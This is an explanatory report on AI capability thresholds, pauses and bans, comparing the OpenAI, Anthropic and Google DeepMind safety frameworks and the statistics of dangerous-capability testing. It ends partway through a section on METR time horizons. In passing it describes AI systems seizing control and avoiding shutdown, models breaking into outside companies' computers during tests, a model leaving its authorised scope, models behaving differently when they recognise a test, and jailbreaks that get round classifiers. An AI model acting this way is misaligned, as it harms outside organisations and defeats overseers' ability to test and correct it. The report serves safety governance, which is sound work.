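# Capability thresholds and the case for not building general AI

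## General AI, catastrophe and the stages at which it can be stopped

A capability threshold is a specified ability, such as being able to guide a novice through building a biological weapon, that requires a developer to add safeguards or stop once a model has it. It is one of several measures that AI companies and governments have proposed or adopted to prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or a permanent loss of human control. Other measures limit the computing used in training, monitor models while they run, or shut them down. Some people go further and propose not building the most dangerous kind of system, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), or general AI. How much any of these measures can achieve depends on what the term "general AI" covers and on when in a system's development someone can still intervene.

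### What general AI is

"Human-level AI" is a common but poor definition of general AI. People's abilities vary too much for there to be a single human level, and a system can far exceed everyone at arithmetic while falling short at abstract reasoning. The physicist Anthony Aguirre raises both objections in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) and proposes that AGI stand for autonomy (independence of action), generality (the range of tasks a system can take on and adapt to) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). General AI has all three to a high degree. In March 2025, Aguirre thought only humans had this combination.

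Many AI systems have two of the three properties of autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car acts on its own and drives well, but it can only drive. A passive model that answers expert questions on law, chemistry and programming is intelligent and general, but it affects the world only when a person acts on its answers. A modest personal assistant that books flights and fills in forms unprompted is autonomous and general, but not especially intelligent. Aguirre uses these cases to sort systems for legal liability, with the harshest rules for systems that have all three properties. A system's category can change, however, because someone can add a missing property later. Aguirre notes in his survey of AI abilities that engineers can turn a language model into an agent with a software wrapper, so the passive expert model could become autonomous this way.

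General AI here means a system that matches or exceeds skilled people across most cognitive tasks and can act on its own. Aguirre sets a higher standard for "full" AGI, which must match or exceed top experts in essentially everything. He concedes that no individual human meets this standard. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. As a lower bound, Aguirre suggests picturing many AGIs, each better than the leading human expert, running at a hundred times human speed and coordinating closely. General AI could lead to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors, which then do the same. If that process is fast, a measure aimed at superintelligence may have to take effect while systems are still general AI.

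### Two routes to catastrophe

The first route is misuse. Few people want to cause mass death, and most of those who do lack the skill, which a sufficiently capable model could supply. *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of Aguirre's Keep The Future Human, describes terrorists and rogue states armed with biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and regimes that gain nuclear expertise they could not otherwise have had, without AI making defence correspondingly easier. Developers respond with safeguards, such as training models to refuse requests for this kind of help. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues that misuse depends on which safeguards developers build and how they test them. Not building general AI would leave part of this route open, because a passive system that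 knows enough virology could also be misused.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against people's wishes and people can no longer correct them. A system might seize control, because a competent enough agent with even a harmless goal, such as making money, would find money, influence and freedom from being switched off useful for reaching it. People might also cede control. In an example from Keep The Future Human, a chief executive whose competitors rely on fast AI advisers has to do the same, and ends up approving decisions she cannot follow. Aguirre considers loss of control extremely likely by one path or the other. Amodei thinks it depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents from 2026 in which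 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into other organisations' computers. Several happened during security tests, and Meta blamed a misconfigured test. These incidents are good evidence that developers struggle to contain their models, but much weaker evidence that a model would seek lasting power.

### The life of a model

A developer first needs computing power, or compute. Aguirre puts the training of leading models at the time he wrote at 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. If everyone on Earth did one calculation every five seconds, matching that total would take around a billion years. The chips that make this feasible come through a very narrow supply chain. ASML alone builds the machines that etch them, TSMC manufactures the vast majority, and a handful of firms design them. A government therefore has few companies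 to deal with. Manufacturers could also build in locks that reveal a chip's location, restrict which other chips it can connect to, or let it run only on an allowance that someone must renew. Without such locks, the seller cannot control a chip after selling it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in December 2026 members of Congress questioned the head of the chip designer Nvidia about the alleged diversion of its chips to China.

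The next stage is pretraining. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, and the training software improves the predictions by adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. In a post published by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, on 22 November 2026, its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki describes pretraining as the step that creates a model's latent capabilities, which everything later draws out. He adds that nobody could tell beforehand which abilities would appear at which level of predictive accuracy. This is a problem for any rule based on abilities, because the developer learns whether a model has a given ability only after spending much of the money. Some measures can apply sooner. A regulator could cap the compute, developers could agree a limit on predictive accuracy, and Amodei would have companies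 assess the risks before each new training run, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. This stage produces refusals and large gains in ability. Aguirre cites a test of doctoral-level science questions on which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 56 per cent and its o1, a model trained to write out long chains of reasoning before it answers, scored 78 per cent. Pachocki concedes that such reasoning drastically increases capability without improving the measure of prediction he wants to use for common limits. A limit on pretraining alone would miss these gains. Evaluators have to test the model again after this stage, and again when engineers connect it to new tools.

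Before a company releases a model to customers, its own staff use it, often to build the next one. Outsiders can see little of what happens in this period, and the model can already cause harm outside the company. Google disclosed in September 2026 that a Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May. KTVU notes that the disclosure followed an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*. Anthropic found three break-ins by Claude only when it reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs. One response is to place independent evaluators inside the company with the same access as employees. Another is to make the company wait before a new model helps to design its successor. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Amodei wants Congress to require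 60 to 90 days.

Customers usually use a released model by sending requests to the company's servers. The weights stay on those servers, so the company can still refuse a request, cut off a user or withdraw the model. But it cannot take back answers that people have already copied, and Aguirre warns that rolling back a system is extremely difficult after deployment, particularly once others have built equally capable systems.

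Once a model's weights have been published or stolen, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and retrain it to drop its refusals. Compute is much less of an obstacle at this point, because training involves running the model a huge number of times and adjusting it in between, while someone who has the weights only needs to run it. The original developer cannot shut down these copies. The remaining options are mostly defensive, such as repairing vulnerable software and tightening security at biological laboratories. The weights have to be protected before this happens, and UA.News reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters for this reason.

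| Stage | Measures that can act there | Who can take them | What nobody can undo if they fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying compute | Export controls, reporting of large purchases, locks built into chips | Governments, chip makers, data-centre owners | Chips without locks keep working wherever they end up |
| Pretraining | Risk assessment before the run, a cap on compute or predictive accuracy, a delay | The developer, a regulator, several developers by agreement | Staff know how to produce a model this capable, even if they delete it |
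| Later training | Tests for dangerous abilities, training in refusal, halting the run | The developer, outside evaluators, a regulator | Techniques that drew out an ability work on other models too |
| Use inside the company | Monitoring, isolation from the internet, embedded evaluators, a waiting period before the model works on its successor | The developer, evaluators, a regulator | Damage to outside systems; research insights already in the next model |
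| Release | Licensing, restricted access, refusals, withdrawal | The developer, a regulator | Harm done and information given out before withdrawal |
| After publication or theft of the weights | Defence of likely targets, control of large computing clusters, prosecution | Governments, infrastructure operators, data-centre owners | Copies of the weights, which nobody can recall |

Going down the table, more is known about the model at each stage, but mistakes become harder to reverse. A cap on compute applies to systems whose abilities nobody has seen, so it will block some harmless ones. A test before release examines the actual model, but by then the weights exist and the developer has a strong commercial reason to use them. Aguirre sees this trade-off as grounds for precaution and thinks it is dangerous to build a system first and judge its safety afterwards. Someone who trusts the tests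 more, or who expects a rival to build the system anyway, could consider it good enough to intervene at the later stages.

### Threshold, pause, pacing, moratorium, ban

Amodei's November essay shows how easy it is to confuse these terms. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", then announces that Anthropic will delay its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. These positions are consistent, because he is rejecting a halt to the whole field and delaying one run at one company, but a reader who calls both "a pause" will think he is contradicting himself.

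A threshold has no effect until somebody attaches a consequence to crossing it. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei has called for blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. Thresholds can also be set for compute or risk. A compute threshold is based on the number of operations used in training, and Aguirre proposes an initial hard cap of 10²⁷ FLOP. A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm, whatever the model can do.

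A pause is a temporary stop to some training, release or use, with a date or condition for resuming. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI suspended training and evaluation for its most capable models. Pacing slows the growth of capabilities without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it more narrowly, as moderating when AI systems above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. A single company can also pace itself. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that a laboratory work out how fast it can safely advance and commit to going no faster, unless it would then fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. In a close race, most laboratories could probably convince themselves that this exception applied.

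A moratorium usually means a suspension that an authority or an agreement imposes on everyone it covers. The global mechanism to slow or pause development that Anthropic floated in June 2026 comes close. Anthropic said it would need the leading laboratories to take part and a credible way of showing that they had slowed down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. A ban has no built-in end. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the bill Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled in September 2026 would prohibit superintelligence permanently. Aguirre's proposal falls between the two, as governments would prohibit full AGI and superintelligence now, and humanity might choose to build them later, once it had the science and institutions to do so safely.

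Real proposals combine thresholds, pauses and pacing. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit (a threshold), stay below it until they have better ways of monitoring AI behaviour (a pause for whoever reaches it), and then set further limits one at a time (pacing).

### Why the question is live in December 2026

Within nine days in November 2026, leaders of two of the foremost AI companies asked for limits on their own industry. Pachocki published his proposal on the 22nd and Amodei his essay on the 30th. A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI released *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. Some doubt that the companies are sincere. When Anthropic proposed its global mechanism in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the call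 was genuine. Congress now has three serious bills that would let the government block dangerous models, and one of them, the draft SAFE AI Act, would also let a federal agency require limits on how fast capabilities grow. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that the Democrats' midterm victories make legislation more likely, though President Trump opposes broad restrictions. When a law takes effect may matter as much as whether it passes. Pachocki thinks AI systems could produce a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, too fast for work on alignment and monitoring to keep up. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues note that most of its other provisions would take effect only after 18 months, in mid-2028 at the earliest.

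## How capability thresholds work

Congress has not passed any of these bills, so most capability thresholds in force today are ones that developers set for themselves. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that have published policies that set them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Each developer chooses which ability to set a threshold for and what happens when a model reaches it, and can later change either.

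### From a threat to a safeguard

To set a capability threshold, a developer starts with an attack someone might attempt. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes one in which a person or small group with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, wants to make and release a biological weapon. Most such people would fail, because they lack practical skill and no specialist would help them. The developer then decides what a model would need to do to make up for the missing specialist. Anthropic sets the threshold at a model that can "significantly help" people with this background make or obtain, and then deploy, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage, though it doesn't attach a number to "significantly".

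The developer then tests whether the model has the ability. Exam questions on virology are easy to run, but they measure only what the model knows. A more realistic test gives two groups of novices the same task, usually a harmless stand-in for a dangerous one, and lets only one group use the model. The difference between their results is the model's "uplift". Evaluators also have to try as hard as an attacker would to draw out the model's abilities, which is easy to get wrong. When Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Even a well-run test can mislead, so in October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and began requiring its staff to argue that a model was still far enough from the threshold. If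 they cannot, Anthropic has to act as though the model has the ability.

The scenario also determines the safeguards. Anthropic planned its safeguards against novice weapon-makers, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), in four layers. The company limits which users get fewer restrictions. Classifiers, which are separate models that score text as the main model produces it, cut off dangerous answers. The company also runs slower, more thorough monitoring to find attempts the classifiers missed. Staff search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round the safeguards, and retrain the classifiers against them. The model should refuse a novice who asks for help with a pathogen, and a rewording that gets past the safeguards should not work for long.

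None of this stops someone who steals the weights, so ASL-3 also includes security. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a widely shared jailbreak than through theft. That argument is reasonable for novices, but the policy's other biological threshold concerns a team with millions of dollars that could use a model in place of one of the few hundred specialists able to develop a new weapon at least as destructive as Covid-19. The argument would be a poor one there, because such a team could pay for a break-in.

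For this second threshold, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security at roughly level 4 on the RAND Corporation's five-level scale, a level meant to withstand most operations by capable states. In its own, weaker plan, Anthropic promises to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses and to tell policymakers about the most worrying routes to such a weapon.

### Why developers do not limit risk directly

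A risk threshold directly limits what people ultimately care about, the chance of a catastrophe and how bad it would be. A regulator might, for example, forbid any release that added more than a stated yearly chance of an attack killing thousands. To apply that rule to biological weapons, a developer would need an estimate along these lines:

added attacks per year ≈ N × e × u

Here N is the number of people who would try each year with the model's help, e is the share of them who get past the safeguards, and u is how much the model raises their chance of success. In an invented example, if 20 people try, a tenth get past the safeguards and the model adds one percentage point to their chances, the result is 0.02 extra attacks a year, or one in fifty years. If 200 people try, it is one in five years. Tests with novices give some evidence about u, and attempts to break the safeguards give some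 about e. Hardly anyone has good evidence about N, because such attempts are rare and secret. The answer also depends on what attackers could have done without this model, which is hard to establish.

A capability threshold avoids most of this because it depends only on u. Whoever sets it has judged that once the uplift is large enough, releasing the model without safeguards would be too risky for any plausible N. The developer still has to estimate risk, but only once, when setting the threshold, and staff can then test the model against it before release. The drawback is that the threshold doesn't adjust when circumstances change. For example, a new vaccine could make an attack much less deadly, but the model would still exceed the threshold.

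OpenAI has changed what its thresholds measure. Its first framework, from 2023, scored the risk that remained after safeguards, and the company had said it would release no model rated above "medium" (Fortune, 2025). Since April 2025 its levels have described capability, so a model rated "High" keeps that rating regardless of its safeguards.

The two kinds of threshold can give different answers for the same model, since a model can be very capable and still unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. The case for safety therefore rests on judgements about risk, which are hard to make precise. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026),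 published in August, words its main claims as "low", "very unlikely" or "somewhat likely to be mitigated", and it would be difficult to show that Anthropic had broken a limit expressed that way.

### The three frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is still at version 2, dated 15 April 2025. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026 after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but no replacement appears to have come out since. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union, but it described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for its approach to the most serious risks. Anthropic's policy is at version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026.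 Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* reached version 3.1 on 17 April 2026.

| | OpenAI, version 2 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack; AI self-improvement | Biological and chemical weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research, for now tested only on AI research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; AI research; misalignment |
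| Levels | High and Critical | Separate thresholds for known and novel weapons; one threshold in each other domain | Tracked Capability Levels, then Critical Capability Levels |
| What a level triggers | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development as well | Known weapons: ASL-3. Novel weapons: the same for more uses. Misalignment: disclosure in Risk Reports. Automated research: security projects, logging of all critical AI development, outside review | Tracked: proportionate assessment and safeguards. Critical: the most rigorous safeguards and a safety case |
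| Who decides | Company leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case leans on rivals' risks | An internal governance body |
| Exceptions | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a comparable system without comparable safeguards | May proceed because its own added risk is small; promises to delay only in two scenarios that depend on rivals | Notes that its security measures work fully only if the industry adopts them |

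A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary of the policy, reports that no Google DeepMind model can be broadly deployed until an internal body has approved a safety case for it. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that the new Tracked levels, which apply in certain domains, prompt action when a risk becomes significant but is not yet critical. These levels are a sensible response to fast progress, because a company with only one threshold may find that a model has already passed it. Version 3.1 also raises the security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-funded criminal groups.

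The same model can cross a threshold under one company's policy and have none to cross under another's. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattack, while OpenAI has reached its highest cyberattack level. At all three companies, the people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold work for the company that wants to sell it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission, is a partial exception. It can request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers.

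### OpenAI's cyber levels in use

OpenAI's cybersecurity rating for its models rose from High to Critical in about seven months. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published with the coding model on 5 February 2026, treated the model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. It was the first model OpenAI launched at that level. High roughly means that a model removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from operating at scale, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI released the model with safeguards, as its framework allows.

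The Critical threshold is much higher. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. By 1 September it had gathered more evidence, and its *Path to Astra* concluded that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

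In this case, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August the company paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until the 28th. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to computing costs. OpenAI then announced the crossing and set out the safeguards it considered sufficient in the same post.

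Two days later, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users due to get it within days. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have access to the model's full cyber abilities.

The system seems to have worked as its designers intended. The threshold led to a delay, new safeguards and a narrower release, and OpenAI probably would not have accepted all three without a public rule. But the company wrote the Critical standard when it already had a Critical model and customers waiting for it, which is the worst time to decide how much safety is enough. Its framework also has no level above Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had warned that the framework was not "much of a commitment" because it did not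 specify how confident OpenAI must be in its safeguards.

OpenAI was stricter with the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in September that the company had shelved the planned release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. No cyber level measures that kind of behavioural failing. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, describes safety reviews at each stage from research to release, with separate attention to whether a model is aligned. These reviews may now matter more than the levels.

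### Changing the consequence

The main weakness of a self-imposed threshold is that the developer can keep the threshold but change what happens when a model reaches it. Anthropic did this in February 2026. It had previously committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed deployment only if a model was far enough below the next threshold, or if the required safeguards were in place and a further assessment had shown that they were enough. Version 3.0 dropped the commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger and the new one as more flexible responses.

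Anthropic now has one list of what it plans to do regardless of what other companies do, and another of what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low. It says it cannot commit to following the second list on its own. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and a Risk Report every three to six months.

Anthropic's main reason for giving up the pledge is that risk depends on every developer. If one pauses to build safeguards and the rest carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models. Semafor reports that an executive told *Time* it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also found that listing specific controls for future models was too rigid. The first argument is serious, but Anthropic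 writes in the policy that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen" and only looks likely enough to prepare for. The company therefore gave up the pledge before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. In a companion post, he objected that Anthropic was no longer committed to holding back a potentially unsafe model if someone else had released one first, and asked why any other company should now make a commitment that Anthropic could not. GovAI, a research institute on AI governance, was more favourable in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It welcomed the roadmap and the reports, though these rely largely on what the company says about itself, and worried that others would use the change as an excuse to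 weaken their own policies. On balance, GovAI thought it better to be honest about constraints than to retain a promise the company would not follow in practice.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence from inside Anthropic, replies that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. It accepts that people could easily have thought the company was making commitments it could not later abandon. In April Anthropic added a sentence clarifying that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate.

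The defence describes the text correctly, but it does not really answer the complaint. Any company is free to pause. A pledge matters because a company that makes one will be harmed if it fails to pause, and this pledge helped Anthropic attract staff and goodwill partly because people believed that breaking it would harm the company. GovAI's point is stronger. If Anthropic would have abandoned the pledge the first time keeping it hurt the company, outsiders are better off knowing that now, while there is still time to write a law.

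A company can have good reasons to revise a threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic downgraded its threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own, because it had come to think that the level it had chosen did not justify ASL-3. It may well have been right. But a company that simply found a rule inconvenient would publish much the same explanation, so outsiders often cannot tell why a threshold was changed. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, the board approves them after consulting the Trust, and nobody outside the company can veto them.

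### When a rival has fewer safeguards

OpenAI had made its rules depend partly on what competitors do before Anthropic dropped its pledge. Fortune reported in April 2025 that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets conditions for adjusting the rules in this way. OpenAI would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

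Anthropic instead lists the cases in which it will delay. These cases apply to "highly capable" models, which it defines as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
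- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will hold back until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

This leaves out the most likely case, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. In that case, Anthropic may go ahead on the ground that its own models add little to a risk others have already created. If it does, it must publish an analysis of its competitors and of the benefits of continuing, describe what it has done to press for regulation, and get approval from the board and the Trust. These are real procedural burdens, but they do not commit Anthropic to stopping.

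Clauses like these reinforce each other. If one company relaxes a safeguard because a second has none, a third can cite both to justify relaxing its own, and the first can later cite the third. Each may be right that it adds little risk, while the total risk keeps rising. OpenAI's condition about overall risk would prevent this if OpenAI applied it strictly, but the company itself judges whether the condition is met.

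Amodei thinks competition can also push companies toward responsible practices. When recruits join Anthropic because of such a practice, he tells them to let the companies they turned down know, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in it. This is plausible for measures that are cheap or good for a company's reputation. Anthropic's policy is similarly limited. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to catch up, but not necessarily a delay.

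### A threshold met on a forecast

In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. It considers the threshold met if either its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI capabilities are improving at double the previous rate, plausibly because of automation, and seem likely to accelerate further. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. If normal progress multiplies the effective scale of training by 9 each year, from three times the compute and three times the efficiency, the doubled rate multiplies it by 81 (9 × 9).

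Anthropic clarified this definition in April and changed it again in July. Under the July version, the company has not crossed the threshold if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it enough to keep overall progress constant. Anthropic argues that it wants to detect runaway acceleration, and that a steady trend may just continue. That is fair, but under this rule a company could automate most of its research without crossing the threshold.

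On 10 November Anthropic stated in a share-offering document that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, says Anthropic does not consider that model to have met it, though the assessment is uncertain. The two statements can both be true because the threshold was applied to the whole company in one and to a single model in the other. METR had reported five days before that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026).

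Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report when the report covers a highly capable model. Read literally, this rule does not require a review if the company has met the threshold on a forecast but does not yet have a model that meets it. Anthropic had already given METR access to confidential data, so the exception may make little practical difference this time.

The declaration also did not oblige Anthropic to stop training. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that when Amodei announced the delay to the next pretraining run on 30 November, he attributed it to higher safety and security standards for the next generation of models and said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic's policy lets the company decide how long that delay lasts, unless it has a clear lead or all its close competitors are demonstrably safe.

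## How reliably tests show that a threshold has been crossed

Developers usually decide whether a model has crossed a threshold by testing it, though Anthropic declared its research threshold met on the basis of a forecast. A test can miss a dangerous ability if evaluators run too few trials or don't try hard enough to draw the ability out, if the tasks are too easy or too unlike the real threat, or if the model recognises the test and behaves differently. Tests can also raise false alarms, and most ways of making them miss fewer dangerous abilities also produce more false alarms.

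### Chance and the number of trials

Suppose a model can break into a certain kind of server in 30 per cent of attempts, and evaluators test it ten times. The chance that it never succeeds is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent, and the chance of exactly one success is 10 × 0.3 × 0.7⁹, or about 12 per cent. So about 15 per cent of the time the model succeeds at most once, and the evaluators could easily conclude that it can hardly do the task.

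Even a long run of failures doesn't prove that a model can't do a task. A model that fails all 30 of its trials could still have a true success rate of almost 10 per cent, because a model with that rate would fail 30 times in a row about one time in twenty. As a rule of thumb, if a model fails all *n* trials, the upper limit on its success rate is about 3/*n* at 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out a rate of 1 per cent therefore takes about 300 trials. Low rates matter if attackers can keep trying, since ten attempts at 10 per cent each give a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. This is a bigger problem for cyberattacks, which a script can repeat overnight, than for biology, where an attempt may take weeks.

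Evaluators can compensate with a safety margin, raising the alarm at a lower score than the one that worries them. In the table, a true success rate of 30 per cent counts as dangerous and one of 10 per cent as harmless.

| Evaluators raise the alarm at | Chance of missing the dangerous model | Chance of flagging the harmless one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more successes in 10 | 15% | 26% |
| 1 or more successes in 10 | 3% | 65% |
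| 10 or more successes in 50 | 4% | 2% |

With ten trials, raising the alarm after one success instead of two catches nearly every dangerous model, but also flags the harmless model about two times in three. A false alarm can delay a release and lead to safeguards that block legitimate requests from virologists or security researchers. Fifty trials make both errors rare. Running that many is practical when a computer marks the answers, but much less so when each trial requires a person to work in a laboratory for two months.

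### Trying less hard than an attacker

Extra trials do not help if evaluators get less out of the model than an attacker would. Evaluators might leave out basic techniques, as Anthropic did in some of its tests, or mistake a model's refusal to do a task for an inability to do it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, advises developers to distinguish refusals from real limitations.

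Suppose weak prompting halves the dangerous model's success rate, from 30 to 15 per cent. Evaluators who raise the alarm when at least 20 per cent of trials succeed would then miss the model 54 per cent of the time with ten trials and 79 per cent of the time with 50. The larger test does worse because it estimates the 15 per cent rate more precisely, and that rate is below the alarm threshold. The evaluators could not tell from the result that their prompting was weak.

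Evaluators could allow for attackers being better at prompting by halving the alarm level to five successes in 50, which cuts the misses to 11 per cent. But if their own prompting was already as good as an attacker's, they would flag the harmless model 57 per cent of the time. To choose a sensible margin, they need to know how much an attacker could improve the model's performance, which is hard to know until attackers have had the model for a while.

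### Novices in a biology laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public test of whether AI helps novices with hands-on biology, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants had to work out for themselves how to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus of a kind used to carry genes. Together these tasks stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. A randomly chosen 77 participants could use the internet and the leading AI models, without the usual safety classifiers, while the other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

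Four people with AI models (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five without (6.6 per cent). With only nine successes in total, this is weak evidence about whether the models helped. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

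The partial results suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the AI group, 69 per cent grew cells successfully, against 55 per cent in the other group, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They concluded that a larger effect was unlikely.

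That upper limit is reasonable for these participants and these models, but it is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do with a current model. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, which newer ones may get right. Most of the sessions took place before GPT-5 came out. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, though, as a real attacker would. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case.

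Even a precise result might not have shown whether a model had crossed Anthropic's threshold for helping novices. Multiplying the 6.6 per cent success rate by 2.6 gives 17 per cent, but the threshold includes no number to compare that with. The trial was also slow, with the paper coming out almost six months after the last session. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of 2026 models. A developer who wants to release a model next month has to rely on quicker tests, which usually resemble the threat less closely.

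### METR's time horizons

For software, METR uses a quicker measure, the time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It times skilled people on a set of tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and works out how long a task takes people when the model succeeds at it half the time. The calculation fits a curve of this form:

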